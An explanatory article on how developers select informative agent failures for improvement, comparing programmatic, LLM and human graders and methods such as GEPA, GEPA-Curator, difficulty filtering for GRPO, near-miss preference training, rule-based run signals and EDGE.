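# Choosing informative failures to improve AI agents, and how far LLM graders can replace human ones

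## How an agent is improved from its failures

An agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. For example, an agent that handles returns for an online shop reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, asks a question if necessary, issues a refund through the payment system and writes back. Sometimes it refunds the wrong item or rejects a return that the policy allows. Developers often use failures like these to improve agents, but a busy agent produces far more of them than anyone can read, so a person or a program has to choose which ones to use.

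A run is the full record of one attempt, also called a "transcript", "trajectory" or "trace". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. For example, an agent may end its run by telling a customer that their flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

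The scaffold (many papers call it the harness) is the set of prompts, tools and code around the model that makes it an agent. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide it into four parts. One assembles the text the model sees at each step and trims old material. Another controls the flow, for instance by breaking a loop when the agent keeps repeating a command. A third turns the model's output into tool calls, and the fourth checks the work before the agent may stop. According to Shah and Kathrotia, when the same model runs inside different scaffolds, its typical failures depend more on the scaffold's design than on the model family. A failed run is therefore a result of both the model and the scaffold, and the scaffold may be what needs fixing.

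### Three kinds of grader

Learning from failures first requires telling them apart from successes. The cheapest grader is a program that checks the end state. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, uses such a program. Each task comes with the database changes that a correct agent would make. When the conversation ends, the program computes the score r = r_action × r_output. The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct database and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed and 0 otherwise, so the run fails if either factor is 0. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the benchmark has 115 retail tasks, including returns of delivered orders.

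Grading programs are fast and give the same answer every time, but they can reject good work that takes an unexpected form. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, in part because the grading program rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after fixes to the grading and the tasks, and with a less restrictive scaffold. In *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (Mitra and Saluja, 2026), two model-based reviewers audited a tool-use benchmark and judged 146 of its 240 held-out items clearly defective, almost always because the grading program marks a correct response wrong.

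A live shop has a more basic problem, which is that nobody has written down the correct final database for each new customer's request. A program can still enforce rules that hold for every return, such as a refund never exceeding the price paid, but it cannot determine which of two blue jumpers the customer meant.

An LLM grader, also called an LLM judge, is a language model that reads the run or its result and judges whether it is good, usually against written criteria. In a refund example from Anthropic's guide, a program confirms that the ticket is closed and the refund went through, while an LLM grader judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the policy it had looked up. An LLM grader can assess free-form text, which a program mostly cannot, but it costs more, can give different verdicts on the same run, and needs to be calibrated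 against human graders.

People are the third kind of grader. Developers use their verdicts as reference labels to test an LLM grader, with specific measures for how well the two agree. But people are slow and expensive. Anthropic recommends using programs where possible, LLM graders where necessary, and people sparingly, to validate the rest.

### The improvement loop

Improving an agent is a cycle of collecting runs, grading them, choosing cases, finding the cause, making a change and testing it. Shah and Kathrotia divide the cycle more broadly into diagnosing, proposing, validating and deploying, and they include collecting runs in the diagnosing stage. The six-step version is more useful here because it makes choosing cases a separate step.

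Runs come either from practice tasks or from real use. Real use is closer to what matters, but the way developers learn of its failures can give them a distorted picture. User feedback is sparse and self-selected, as Anthropic notes, and leans towards severe problems. The returns agent's customers, for example, will complain if a refund never arrives, but probably not if they receive twice the right amount.

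Grading then sorts the runs, and somebody chooses which failures to study, by methods that range from a random draw to a model's ranking.

The cause of a failure is hard to find from a single run, which can mix accidents, such as a tool that timed out once, with faults that will recur. Shah and Kathrotia describe a test that uses several attempts. If the returns agent identifies the right order in its reasoning but the refund tool rejects the request over a date format, the scaffold is at fault. If the tools work and the agent has the policy text but misjudges the same return on every retry, that suggests a limit of the model, and on their account the system should not change the scaffold.

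Models often misdiagnose their own failures. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write lessons from failed runs without seeing any official verdict or correct answer, then inspected the lessons by hand. Between 25% and 53% of the lessons missed the real cause or invented one, depending on the model, method and benchmark.

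To fix a failure, a developer can change the prompt, the rest of the scaffold or the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, a study of nearly 0.9 million runs, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) labelled each failure by type and then tried different fixes on it. Execution failures gained 9.6 percentage points more from a richer scaffold than from the other fixes on average. Failures of knowledge or reasoning gained 64.5 points more from a stronger model. A written skill, which is a short set of instructions added to the prompt, is the obvious remedy for failures to follow a procedure, but it showed no clear advantage. In 59.7% of the comparisons no single fix worked, so a developer can understand a failure and still have no immediate way to fix it.

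Developers usually change a model's weights by training it on successful runs, which its earlier failures help produce. *Co-Harness* (2026) first uses the failures to improve the scaffold, then runs the model again inside it, keeps mainly the runs that pass the task's checker, and trains the model to make those runs more likely.

The last step is a test on held-out tasks, which the developers keep out of the improvement process and use only to measure its result. The loop in *Regimes* (2026) keeps a repair only if it also works on examples that weren't used to write it. Results from Zhao and colleagues show why a developer would want that rule. When their agents retried the tasks that had produced the lessons, they now solved some of them, but on unseen tasks the gains were small and some agents got worse. Even with only hand-verified lessons, final scores on unseen tasks were no better than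 with no lessons in four of five set-ups.

A gain on held-out tasks doesn't establish that the failures produced it. Mitra and Saluja tested this on 2,997 generated retail decisions. The agent got 70.3% right with its standard scaffold and 80.9% with notes that a larger model had written after reading the agent's mistakes. With notes from the same trial-and-error search but with the mistakes withheld, it got 76.8% right. Reading the failures therefore accounted for about 4 of the 10.6 points gained, though both note-writers knew the target rules beforehand. In full customer conversations, the failure-based notes had no demonstrated benefit, as the agent solved 81.6% of tasks with them and 82.9% without them.

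### GEPA, a reflective prompt optimizer

A reflective prompt optimizer automates most of this loop for the prompt alone, using a model to read runs, work out what went wrong and rewrite the agent's prompt. One such optimizer, *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), keeps a pool of candidate prompts. In each round it takes one prompt from the pool and runs the agent with it on a small batch of training tasks. A grader returns a score for each run and text such as an error message or a failed criterion, and people can add written explanations. A second model reads the runs and feedback, then proposes a revised prompt, which the agent tries on the same batch. If the score improves, the new prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on a separate validation set. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those with the best score on at least one validation task, because always revising the prompt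 with the best overall score tends to stop producing improvements.

GEPA raised a small open model's average score across six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9. A reinforcement-learning method that changed the model's weights reached 48.9, using 24,000 runs per benchmark where GEPA used about 3,900 on average. Later results are more mixed. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA on two newer models and found clear gains in competition mathematics (from 82.8% to 90.4% correct for one of them) but none on questions that require combining facts from several documents.

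### The verdict and the choice

GEPA draws its batches at random. It has a grader that determines whether a run failed, but it has no step for choosing which failures are worth learning from. The model or person that makes this choice is the discriminator, which ranks cases by how much the agent would gain from learning on them. A case is informative if learning from it raises the agent's performance on new tasks more than learning from a randomly chosen case would.

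*GEPA-Curator* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a shopping site. The agent fails to buy an item in one run because it overlooks a required option, and in another because the purchase button is temporarily broken. A perfect grader would mark both runs as failures, but only the first is useful for improving the prompt. An optimizer may respond to the second by instructing the agent to look for another way to buy things, which becomes bad advice as soon as the button works again.

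Yu and colleagues also measured the damage by mixing other tasks into a group on which a better prompt could help. When the added tasks were easy, the agent learned to solve nearly everything with GEPA. When the agent could never solve the added tasks, its performance on the improvable ones peaked at 12 of 16. Correct grading does not prevent this, because a task that nobody could complete really does end in failure every time. Performance reached the same peak when the added tasks had inconsistent results, some of them due to an erratic LLM grader.

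Grading a run and choosing which failures to learn from also call for different evidence. Developers can check a grader's verdict against a reference label, but they can only test a choice by seeing whether the agent does better on new tasks after learning from that failure. Two experienced people may agree that a failure looks instructive and both be wrong. A model may therefore be able to replace people in one job but not the other. An LLM grader with too many false alarms to measure quality might still do well at picking runs for a person to read, since that person will discard the mistakes. People can also do the choosing while a model helps with the work that follows. OpenAI's *building self improving tax agents with codex* describes a deployed product for which practitioners show which errors matter, and Codex, the company's coding agent, then helps to investigate them and propose changes.

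### Why random and chosen samples stay apart

In this invented example, the shop's returns agent makes 2,000 runs a week, and 400 of them (20%) fail. The staff don't know this figure and have to estimate it. They have time to read 300 runs, fewer than the number of failures. They read 200 drawn at random to measure quality and 100 chosen to learn from.

The random 200 will contain about 40 failures, which gives an estimate of 20%. Chance will move that estimate by up to five or six points in most weeks, but it is as likely to raise it as to lower it. The chosen 100 will contain a higher share of failures because the discriminator looks for them. Suppose 70 of them are failures. If the staff pool everything they read, they count 110 failures in 300 runs and report a failure rate of 37%, nearly double the true rate. Then suppose the discriminator improves and next week finds 90 failures in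 its 100. The pooled rate rises to 43%, and the shop concludes that its agent is getting worse even though the agent has not changed.

The usual statistical correction for uneven sampling doesn't work for the 100 chosen runs. It requires every run to have a known, nonzero chance of selection, but the discriminator takes only the top of its ranking, so runs below the cutoff have no chance.

The staff should draw the random 200 from all 2,000 runs before the discriminator picks from the remaining 1,800. If the discriminator picked first, its 100 picks would remove 70 failures, leaving 330 among 1,900 runs. A random sample of those runs would then give an estimated failure rate of about 17% on average, rather than the true 20%.

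Using one random sample of 300 runs for both purposes would be simpler, but it would make rare faults harder to find. A fault that occurs in ten runs a week would turn up only once or twice in the sample, too seldom for anyone to see a pattern, and the staff would spend much of their time reading runs in which nothing went wrong. If they then rewrote the prompt around the failures in that sample and tested it on the same customers' requests, they would be measuring how well it fixes known cases, which Zhao and colleagues found to be a poor guide to unseen tasks. Drawing a fresh random sample of 200 runs each week avoids this problem.

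## What makes a failure informative, and cheap ways to find such cases

The direct way to find informative cases is to measure how much the agent improves from each one, but for the returns agent's 400 weekly failures, that would mean changing and testing the agent 400 times. People therefore choose cases by properties they can observe beforehand, and they disagree about which property matters.

Some researchers look for difficult tasks, meaning ones the agent rarely completes over repeated attempts. Others want tasks with a middling success rate, or failed runs that nearly succeeded. Developers who read runs themselves tend to want evidence they can act on, while businesses care about how often a fault occurs and how much damage it does.

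These definitions often pick different cases. Suppose that three faults account for some of the shop's failures:

| Fault | Failures a week | Success rate if the agent retries the same request | Cost of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund tool rejects the date format of older orders | 80 | 0% | £3 |
| The agent refunds the wrong one of two similar items | 50 | 50% | £8 |
| The agent refunds the same purchase twice | 4 | 95% | £60 |

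The date fault ranks first on both difficulty and frequency. The wrong-item fault ranks first if we prefer a middling success rate, and also on total cost, at £400 a week against £240 for each of the others. The double refund ranks first only on severity. The date fault is also the closest to success, since the agent does everything right until the last call, so an agent can nearly complete a task that is impossible for it.

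Which fault would bring the largest gain if fixed depends on what the developer can change. One line of code in the scaffold would remove the 80 date failures. For training the model's weights, the wrong-item fault would be a better choice, because training on the date failures would either achieve nothing or teach the model to work around a broken tool. How informative a failure is therefore depends on the agent and the type of fix, and it changes as the agent improves.

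However "informative" is defined, a fair test of a selection method compares it with a random sample of the same size. Random sampling takes almost no effort, includes common faults roughly in proportion to their frequency, and has no systematic blind spots. Several selection methods have done no better.

### Why success rates near one half help in reinforcement learning

The preference for middling success rates comes from reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards. The agent attempts a task, a checker gives a reward r of 1 or 0, and training makes the actions in successful runs more likely. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), runs the agent several times on the same task and compares each run with the group:

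advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes a run's actions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If one run in eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. If four succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

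The chance of a wasted group depends on the task's success rate p. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) gives the probability that all G runs in a group agree as p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight runs, all of them fail about 66% of the time at p = 0.05 and about 17% of the time at p = 0.2. At p = 0.5, all eight agree less than 1% of the time.

The agent also learns more from groups with mixed results when p is near one half. The reward r is always 0 or 1 and averages p, so its variance is p(1 − p), which is zero at both extremes and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. Mahrooghi and colleagues show that the size of the average update is √(p(1 − p)) times a second factor that measures how much the changes favoured by successful runs differ from those favoured by failed ones. The first factor is 0.22 at p = 0.05 and 0.5 at p = 0.5. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same optimum with a different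 model of training, and reports that a grader with uneven errors shifts the optimum but leaves it in the middle range.

The second factor varies from task to task, and neither factor measures how well what the model learns from one task transfers to others. The derivation shows which tasks will change the model most in the next training step, but not necessarily which tasks will improve the agent. It is also of little use to a developer who edits prompts or code, who may need only one failed run with a clear error message.

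### What filtering by success rate achieves

Most of the controlled tests use maths problems, where a program can check the answer. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a small model and re-estimated p during training from 16 attempts per problem. The model averaged 26.3% on five benchmarks without a filter, and 30.1% when they kept only problems with p between 0.3 and 0.7. With filters that removed problems from only one end of the range, it averaged between 23.8% and 25.9%, which is worse than with no filter. One of these filters removed only the problems that the model never solved, which carry no signal, so the lower score probably reflects chance variation between training runs, and differences of about a point in these results mean little.

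Estimating p this way wastes runs on problems that the filter then rejects. Mahrooghi and colleagues instead trained a separate small model to predict from a problem's text how much the results on it would vary. Across five models, accuracy on held-out maths problems was 2.7 to 4.3 points higher than with unfiltered training.

*DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering mainly saves time. Six ways of picking problems with p near 0.5 gave final accuracies of 67.9% to 69.8%, compared with 67.4% for random selection. The existing methods' estimates of p also became less accurate after about 40 training steps, as the model learned, and many problems they rated as middling were in fact easy or impossible for the current model.

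In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) found that models improved more when trained on hard problems than on medium ones. They trained three models on a tenth of the available problems, selected at random or by difficulty. On school maths, the hardest tenth raised one model's accuracy by 39.4 points, compared with 34.9 for a random tenth, 24.3 for a medium tenth and 8.3 for the easiest tenth. Across all six combinations of model and task, the hardest problems worked best, and random selection did at least as well as medium difficulty.

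This conflicts less with the p(1 − p) argument than it seems. "Medium" here meant near the pool's median, which can be far from p = 0.5 if the model already solves most of the problems. Success rates also rise during training, so a problem that starts at p = 0.2 passes through the middle range, while one that starts at 0.7 soon leaves it. For the same model, groups with mixed results made up 29.5% of training steps on the hardest problems and 18.9% on the medium ones.

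The best training tasks may therefore be hard ones that the agent sometimes solves. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), adding maths problems that the model solved only occasionally to the training set almost always improved results. Problems that the model failed in all eight attempts were the least useful and had the most erratic effects. Training on just one such problem sometimes helped but often made the model worse, because its rare successes during training included lucky guesses. On one geometry problem, the checker rewarded a correct answer that the model gave with no reasoning.

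Developers of agents already filter tasks in this way. *ProgAgent* (2026) ran a model eight times on each version of a task and kept the task only if every version had a success rate above 0 and below 0.8, which removed 35 of 250 tasks. For its coding agent, *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) ran the model four times per task, dropped tasks the model always solved, and kept about 5,000 with mixed results. It then added 1,000 tasks the model had failed all four times, to keep the set from being too easy.

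### Tasks that the agent never solves

Some tasks with no recorded success are solvable. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing it eight times in a row, as *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) points out. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026), an agent failed each of 40 tasks in all 64 initial trials. After ordinary GRPO training, it solved 27 of them at least once in four attempts, compared with 36 after training with a modified method.

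Agents fail other tasks because the task or its grader is broken. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks in which hidden tests determine the reward. Models from two families looked for tests that might reject a correct fix, wrote such a fix and ran the tests on it. Of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks that it sometimes solved. On one task, adding a sentence that stated the missing requirement raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight.

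Removing or repairing the faulty tasks improved training. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the same number of original tasks of similar difficulty. Dropping only the never-solved tasks brought no such gain. Those tasks had almost never affected the model. Faulty tasks with mixed results passed this filter and supplied about a fifth of the groups that did affect it.

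A success rate near one half can come from a bad grader. If the returns agent handles a request the same way eight times and an erratic LLM grader passes four of the runs, the task looks ideal for training, although the agent's behaviour never varied. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists faulty graders and data among the usual causes of stalled training, along with tasks that are too easy or effectively impossible. Before using success rates to choose cases, the shop's staff should read a few of the runs behind them.

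### Near misses as training contrasts

When every run in a group fails, a pass/fail reward gives the same score to a run that went wrong at the last step and one that never started. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that partial scores avoid this. For example, the WebShop benchmark, a simulated online shop, scores each purchase between 0 and 1 by how well it matches the request.

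When there are no partial scores, researchers can test directly how close a failed run came to success. In *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model picks a point in a failed run and writes a few replacement steps. The original agent then tries three times to finish the task from each replacement. If any attempt succeeds, training makes the replacement steps more likely. Of the coding tasks that the agent had initially failed, it learned to solve 18.9% with this method, compared with 8.1% with ordinary GRPO. Some of the failed runs evidently needed only a short correction to succeed.

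Jung, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving Agents*, use near misses differently, as the worse half of a comparison. They train with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of runs on the same task, a better one e⁺ and a worse one e⁻, and minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(e⁺)/π_ref(e⁺)) − log(π(e⁻)/π_ref(e⁻)) ] )

Here π(e) is the probability that the model in training produces run e, and π_ref(e) is the same probability for a fixed reference model. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the worse run to the better one. Crude differences are enough to separate the two runs if the worse one is hopeless, but the model has to learn what the mistake was if the worse run contains only a late one.

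The method first trains a model on expert runs, then makes two copies of it, a target agent and a failure agent. Both attempt the training tasks, and any run that scores below 1 counts as a failure. The failure agent then trains on pairs of failures, with the higher-scoring one treated as the better run, so it learns to fail narrowly. The target agent trains on expert runs paired with failures from both agents, and on better failures paired with worse ones. The cycle repeats three to five times.

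In one WebShop task, the customer wants a machine-washable curtain of a given size for under $60. An agent trained with an earlier method, ETO, buys an early search result without checking whether it is washable or within budget, and scores 0.50. The failure agent compares several products and checks size, washability and price, but still makes an imperfect purchase, scoring 0.75. In a simulated science task where the goal is to grow a lemon, the ETO agent puts seeds in pots of water and waits. In a near miss from the new method, the agent prepares the soil, plants the seeds and manages pollination before failing at the final action.

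The target agent beat ETO, which uses only expert runs and the agent's own failures. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from 63.0 to 66.7 on WebShop, from 55.5 to 62.0 on unfamiliar science tasks and from 49.4 to 53.8 on database queries. When Jung and colleagues replaced the failure agent with a second agent trained to succeed, the WebShop score was only 62.8, so the extra model alone does not explain the gain.

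Closeness to success may not explain all of the gain either, since the target agent may also have benefited from having more failures and more varied ones. On WebShop, failures that scored above 0.6 rose only from 22.7% to 25.0% of runs, while lower-scoring failures rose from 25.9% to 35.4%, and the failures became more varied overall. The models were also small, and with a 13-billion-parameter model the gain on unfamiliar science tasks was only 0.2 points. A shop that wanted to copy the method would need expert runs and a way to give partial scores on return requests, such as separate credit for finding the right order, item and amount.

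### Rule-based signs of a useful run

Measuring a live agent's success rates takes many runs. After the staff have set aside their random 200 runs, attempting each of the other 1,800 requests eight times would take 14,400 runs, in a copy of the shop where refunds move no money. The staff could instead search the existing runs for visible signs of trouble, which requires no new runs.

*Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) does this with phrase matching and simple rules, without calling a model. In the conversation, the rules detect customers who rephrase or correct a request, give up, or ask for a human, as well as repetitive exchanges and expressions of thanks or success. In the tool calls, they detect actions that achieve nothing and loops, such as repeated calls with the same inputs. They also detect outages and usage limits, but Chen and colleagues exclude these when selecting runs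 to learn from because they do not reflect the agent's decisions.

To test the signs, they took 300 past runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. They picked 100 using the signs, 100 that had at least ten customer messages, and 100 at random. Three expert annotators, who didn't know how each run had been picked, judged whether it gave a developer enough concrete evidence to form at least one plausible idea for improving the agent. The majority judgment decided each run's label.

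| Share of runs judged informative | Rule-based signs | Long conversations | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 runs | 82% | 74% | 54% |
| Failed runs | 96% of 52 | 84% of 70 | 76% of 37 |
| Successful runs | 67% of 48 | 50% of 30 | 41% of 63 |

The signs beat random selection (p < 0.001; here p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the methods were equally good). Their overall lead over the length filter was not statistically significant (p = 0.232), so a team that can only count messages may do almost as well.

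The two methods find different runs, however. The length filter did well largely because 70% of its picks were failures. When Chen and colleagues reweighted each method's picks to match the random sample's mix of failures and successes, the signs scored 77.6%, the length filter 62.7% and random selection 54.0%. The signs' lead over the length filter was significant among failed runs alone. In the retail tasks, which most resemble the returns agent's work, the signs scored 78%, the length filter 66% and random selection 35%. The gaps were narrower in the airline tasks, where all three methods scored between 86% and 96%.

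A pass/fail verdict can miss many problems in successful runs. Of the 32 informative successes found using the signs, the annotators classed at most two as examples of good work. The rest showed problems, such as policy violations or wasteful tool use, that had not changed the final database.

The three annotators agreed only moderately on which runs were informative. Their agreement was 0.48 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, and individual annotators judged between 57% and 74% of the runs informative. On the 130 runs that all three judged informative, their agreement on the main reason was higher, at 0.83. The 82% figure therefore depends on how strict the annotators are, but the comparison between methods is more reliable because the same people labelled every run.

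Chen and colleagues did not use the selected runs to change an agent, so the study measures evidence that a developer could act on, not the gain from acting on it. The customers were also simulated. A developer cannot use the signs to find a run that reads smoothly but is wrong. When the returns agent refunds a purchase twice, the conversation is short and polite, and the customer says thank you. To catch this, the shop would need a separate rule that compares total refunds with the price paid.

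### EDGE: cases that the instructions do not cover

A different approach is to look for cases in which the agent's written instructions don't help. *EDGE* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does this without correct answers or a grader. It starts with a guideline, which is written advice about the task, and a large pool of tasks. The agent attempts each task with the guideline in its prompt. A model then calculates how predictable each of the agent's actions was with and without the guideline.

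For an action at step t, the difficulty d(t) is the average of −log(probability) over the action's tokens, which are the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. A higher d means that the model found the action less likely. The Guideline Effectiveness (GE) score of a task with T steps is

GE = (1/T) Σ log( d_without(t) / d_with(t) )

The published equation starts with a minus sign that contradicts the paper's explanation, so this version follows the explanation. A step contributes log 2, or about 0.69, if the guideline halves the action's difficulty from 1.2 to 0.6, and about −0.04 if the difficulty rises from 0.50 to 0.52.

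A high score means the guideline made the agent's actions much more predictable. A score near zero means it made little difference, and a negative score means the agent acted against it. In one low-scoring WebShop run, the customer wanted a lemon-coloured T-shirt and the agent tried to click a "lemon" button that did not exist, although according to the guideline only the listed buttons work. Low scores can come from a gap in the guideline or from a situation so complicated that the agent ignores the guideline.

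Zhang, Xiong and colleagues applied the score to 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and to 8,500 WebShop requests. People read the 30 lowest-scoring cases for each benchmark and rewrote the guideline. One new piece of advice was to buy a similar product rather than nothing when time is running out. A larger model then used the new guideline to attempt the 800 lowest-scoring tasks, and these runs became training data for two smaller models. Here is how they compared with models trained on 800 runs chosen in other ways:

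| How the 800 cases were chosen | HotpotQA, exact answers (Llama / Mistral) | WebShop, full successes (Llama / Mistral) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.2% / 34.4% | 42.8% / 39.0% |
| Entropy (the model is least certain) | 46.0% / 35.8% | 42.4% / 38.8% |
| Diversity (cases represent the whole pool) | 40.6% / 32.8% | 43.2% / 39.0% |
| High score (only fully correct runs) | 46.6% / 37.2% | 43.6% / 39.2% |
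| Low GE score | 52.4% / 41.8% | 46.0% / 41.2% |

On HotpotQA, low-GE selection had a clear advantage, while selection for diversity did worse than random selection. On WebShop, low-GE selection led by two or three points, which could be chance with only 500 test tasks, and every other method stayed within a point of random selection. Low-GE selection also beat the other methods with about three quarters of their data on HotpotQA and half on WebShop.

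The selected HotpotQA runs were often wrong, averaging about 70 out of 100 against 100 for the high-score method, yet they produced better models. They were also longer, averaging 6.4 steps against 4.6, and included more questions that the benchmark rates as hard. Selecting only correct runs seems to have filled the training set with easy questions. However, the larger model produced all the training runs using the new guideline, which people had written after reading cases similar to the low-GE ones, so the low-GE tasks probably also benefited most from its advice.

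The 30 cases that people read also appear to have been useful. With the rewritten guideline in its prompt and no training, GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the HotpotQA questions exactly, compared with 47.8% when a model had written the guidelines from its own trial and error. But that comparison changes both the writer and the choice of cases. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues did not have people write a guideline from 30 random cases, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from using the GE score and how much from having people read failures.

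## Having an LLM choose the cases

The rules and formulas described so far find only the patterns their designers built into them. An LLM can read a whole run and judge what went wrong, so researchers have also tried using one as the discriminator.

### The TravelPlanner experiment of 2024

Wei, Miin and Miin (2024) made an early attempt in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Dynamic Constraints through Human-in-the-Loop Discriminators*. They compared an LLM discriminator with a human one on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips within a budget and other constraints. The agent ran on GPT-4 Turbo, and they wanted to add one example plan to its prompt.

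Wei and colleagues drew ten candidate plans at random, and each discriminator ranked them by how useful they would be as the example. To get a reference ranking, they put each plan in the prompt, ran the agent three times on 180 validation queries, and sorted the plans by how well the agent met commonsense constraints, such as not visiting the same attraction on several days. Ranking ten plans this way takes 5,400 runs, so a discriminator that could predict the order would save a lot of work.

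The LLM discriminator was GPT-4o-mini, a small model. It read each plan alongside the benchmark's grading code and scored it from 1 to 100, giving higher scores to plans that involved constraints the code checks. Wei and colleagues averaged ten scores per plan.

The human discriminator was a points system for the difficulty of the request:

| Part of the request | Points |
|---|---|
| Length of trip | 0 for 3 days, 1 for 5 days, 2 for 7 days |
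| Cities | 0 for one, 1 for two, 2 for three |
| People | the number of people minus 1 |
| Room rules, such as allowing pets | 1 each |
| Requested cuisines | 1 each |
| Transport request, such as no flights | 1 if there is one |

A 5-day trip to 2 cities for 3 people, with 1 room rule, 2 cuisines and no transport request, scores 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 7.

The agent met every constraint on 14 of 180 queries (7.78%) with the human discriminator's top plan in the prompt, and on 11 (6.11%) with the LLM's top plan. Wei and colleagues concluded that human selection was still better, but two equally good prompts would differ by three or more queries more than half the time. They also reported no result for a plan picked at random, so we can't tell whether either choice was better than a random one.

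The comparison also wasn't really between a person and a model, because although a person designed the points system, any program could apply it, and its scores don't depend on what the agent did. Its ranking matched the reference fairly well on commonsense constraints (R² of 0.69 and 0.79 on two versions of the measure, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly on the final pass rate (0.31). For the LLM, Wei and colleagues reported only that it never ranked the worst plan first. A random ranking of ten plans would also avoid that nine times out of ten.

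Both examples raised the number of queries the agent passed, which was 5 with the original prompt, but lowered the share of hard constraints it met, such as the budget. That share fell from 37.1% to 24.1% with the human discriminator's plan and to 14.3% with the LLM's. The best prompt in the study used neither discriminator. The researchers looked at which constraints the agent tended to break and wrote them into the prompt by hand, and the agent passed 23 queries.

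### GEPA-Curator

Two years later, Yu and colleagues used much stronger models to choose the cases. Their GEPA-Curator adds an LLM, the curator, to the prompt optimizer GEPA. The curator decides for each training task whether the agent should attempt it again, so the batches are no longer chosen at random.

One revision that GEPA made without a curator shows why having one might help. The agent was working on a copy of GitLab, a site that hosts code, and failed two tasks that didn't specify which project or group they were about. GEPA then added an instruction to search exhaustively, starting with the user's own projects. Before this change, the agent had found an accessibility guide in five actions. Afterwards, it searched through menus and folders until it had used all 30 allowed actions, and never found the guide. GEPA had accepted the revision because the score on its batch rose from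 8 to 9.

For each task, the curator reads the earlier runs, the grader's verdicts and how the results changed when the prompt changed. Its instructions list several grounds for skipping a task:

- The agent has mastered it, with several clean successes in separate runs.
- The agent's tools or the website lack something the task requires.
- The same failure has survived several prompt revisions that were relevant to it.
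- The grader gives different verdicts on nearly identical results, or is clearly wrong.

Timeouts and network errors count as no evidence either way. If the curator is unsure, it runs the task.

Skips are temporary because the prompt keeps changing. A revision that helps with one task can break another that the agent had mastered, and a better prompt can make a seemingly impossible task solvable, so the curator reconsiders skipped tasks on each pass through the training set. Late in training, it had typically skipped an "impossible" task for almost nine passes in a row before retrying it, and an erratically graded task for about four.

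The curator also looks for a past success on the same task for the optimizer to compare with a new failure. For the returns agent, it could pair a run in which the agent asked which of two jumpers the customer meant with one in which it guessed. The curator provides a success only if at least one other clean success supports it, so that the optimizer doesn't learn from a lucky verdict. From the middle of training onwards, about half of the failures came with a past success.

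Yu and colleagues compared GEPA-Curator with GEPA and with ACE, a method that collects lessons in a structured playbook. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model. These are the results on held-out tasks with Claude Opus 5 as both curator and prompt writer:

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GEPA | ACE | GEPA-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoBrowse (tasks on four websites) | 73.1% | 79.5% | not tested | 84.5% |
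| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 66.9% | 95.8% | 89.7% | 98.4% |
| AppWorld (coding with app data), normal test | 8.9% | 52.9% | 61.2% | 68.8% |
| AppWorld, harder test | 5.6% | 32.5% | 33.4% | 46.4% |
| τ-bench retail, without the conversation | 52.0% | 82.9% | 61.7% | 82.9% |

With Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Claude Opus 5, GEPA-Curator scored 82.1% on GoBrowse against GEPA's 78.7%, and 84.0% on the retail tasks against GEPA's 75.4%. The retail tasks are the closest to the returns agent's work, but the test included only 35 of them, so we can't conclude much from either the tie or the 8.6-point lead.

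Individual gaps elsewhere are also uncertain, since the GoBrowse results with Gemini come from a single optimization run per website. Yu and colleagues' cheaper version of the curator scored 67.1% on the normal AppWorld test, compared with 58.7% for the original with the same models, so luck may account for several points in any one comparison. Still, with the four websites counted separately, GEPA-Curator beat GEPA in 15 of 16 comparisons and tied in the other, which would be very surprising if curation did nothing.

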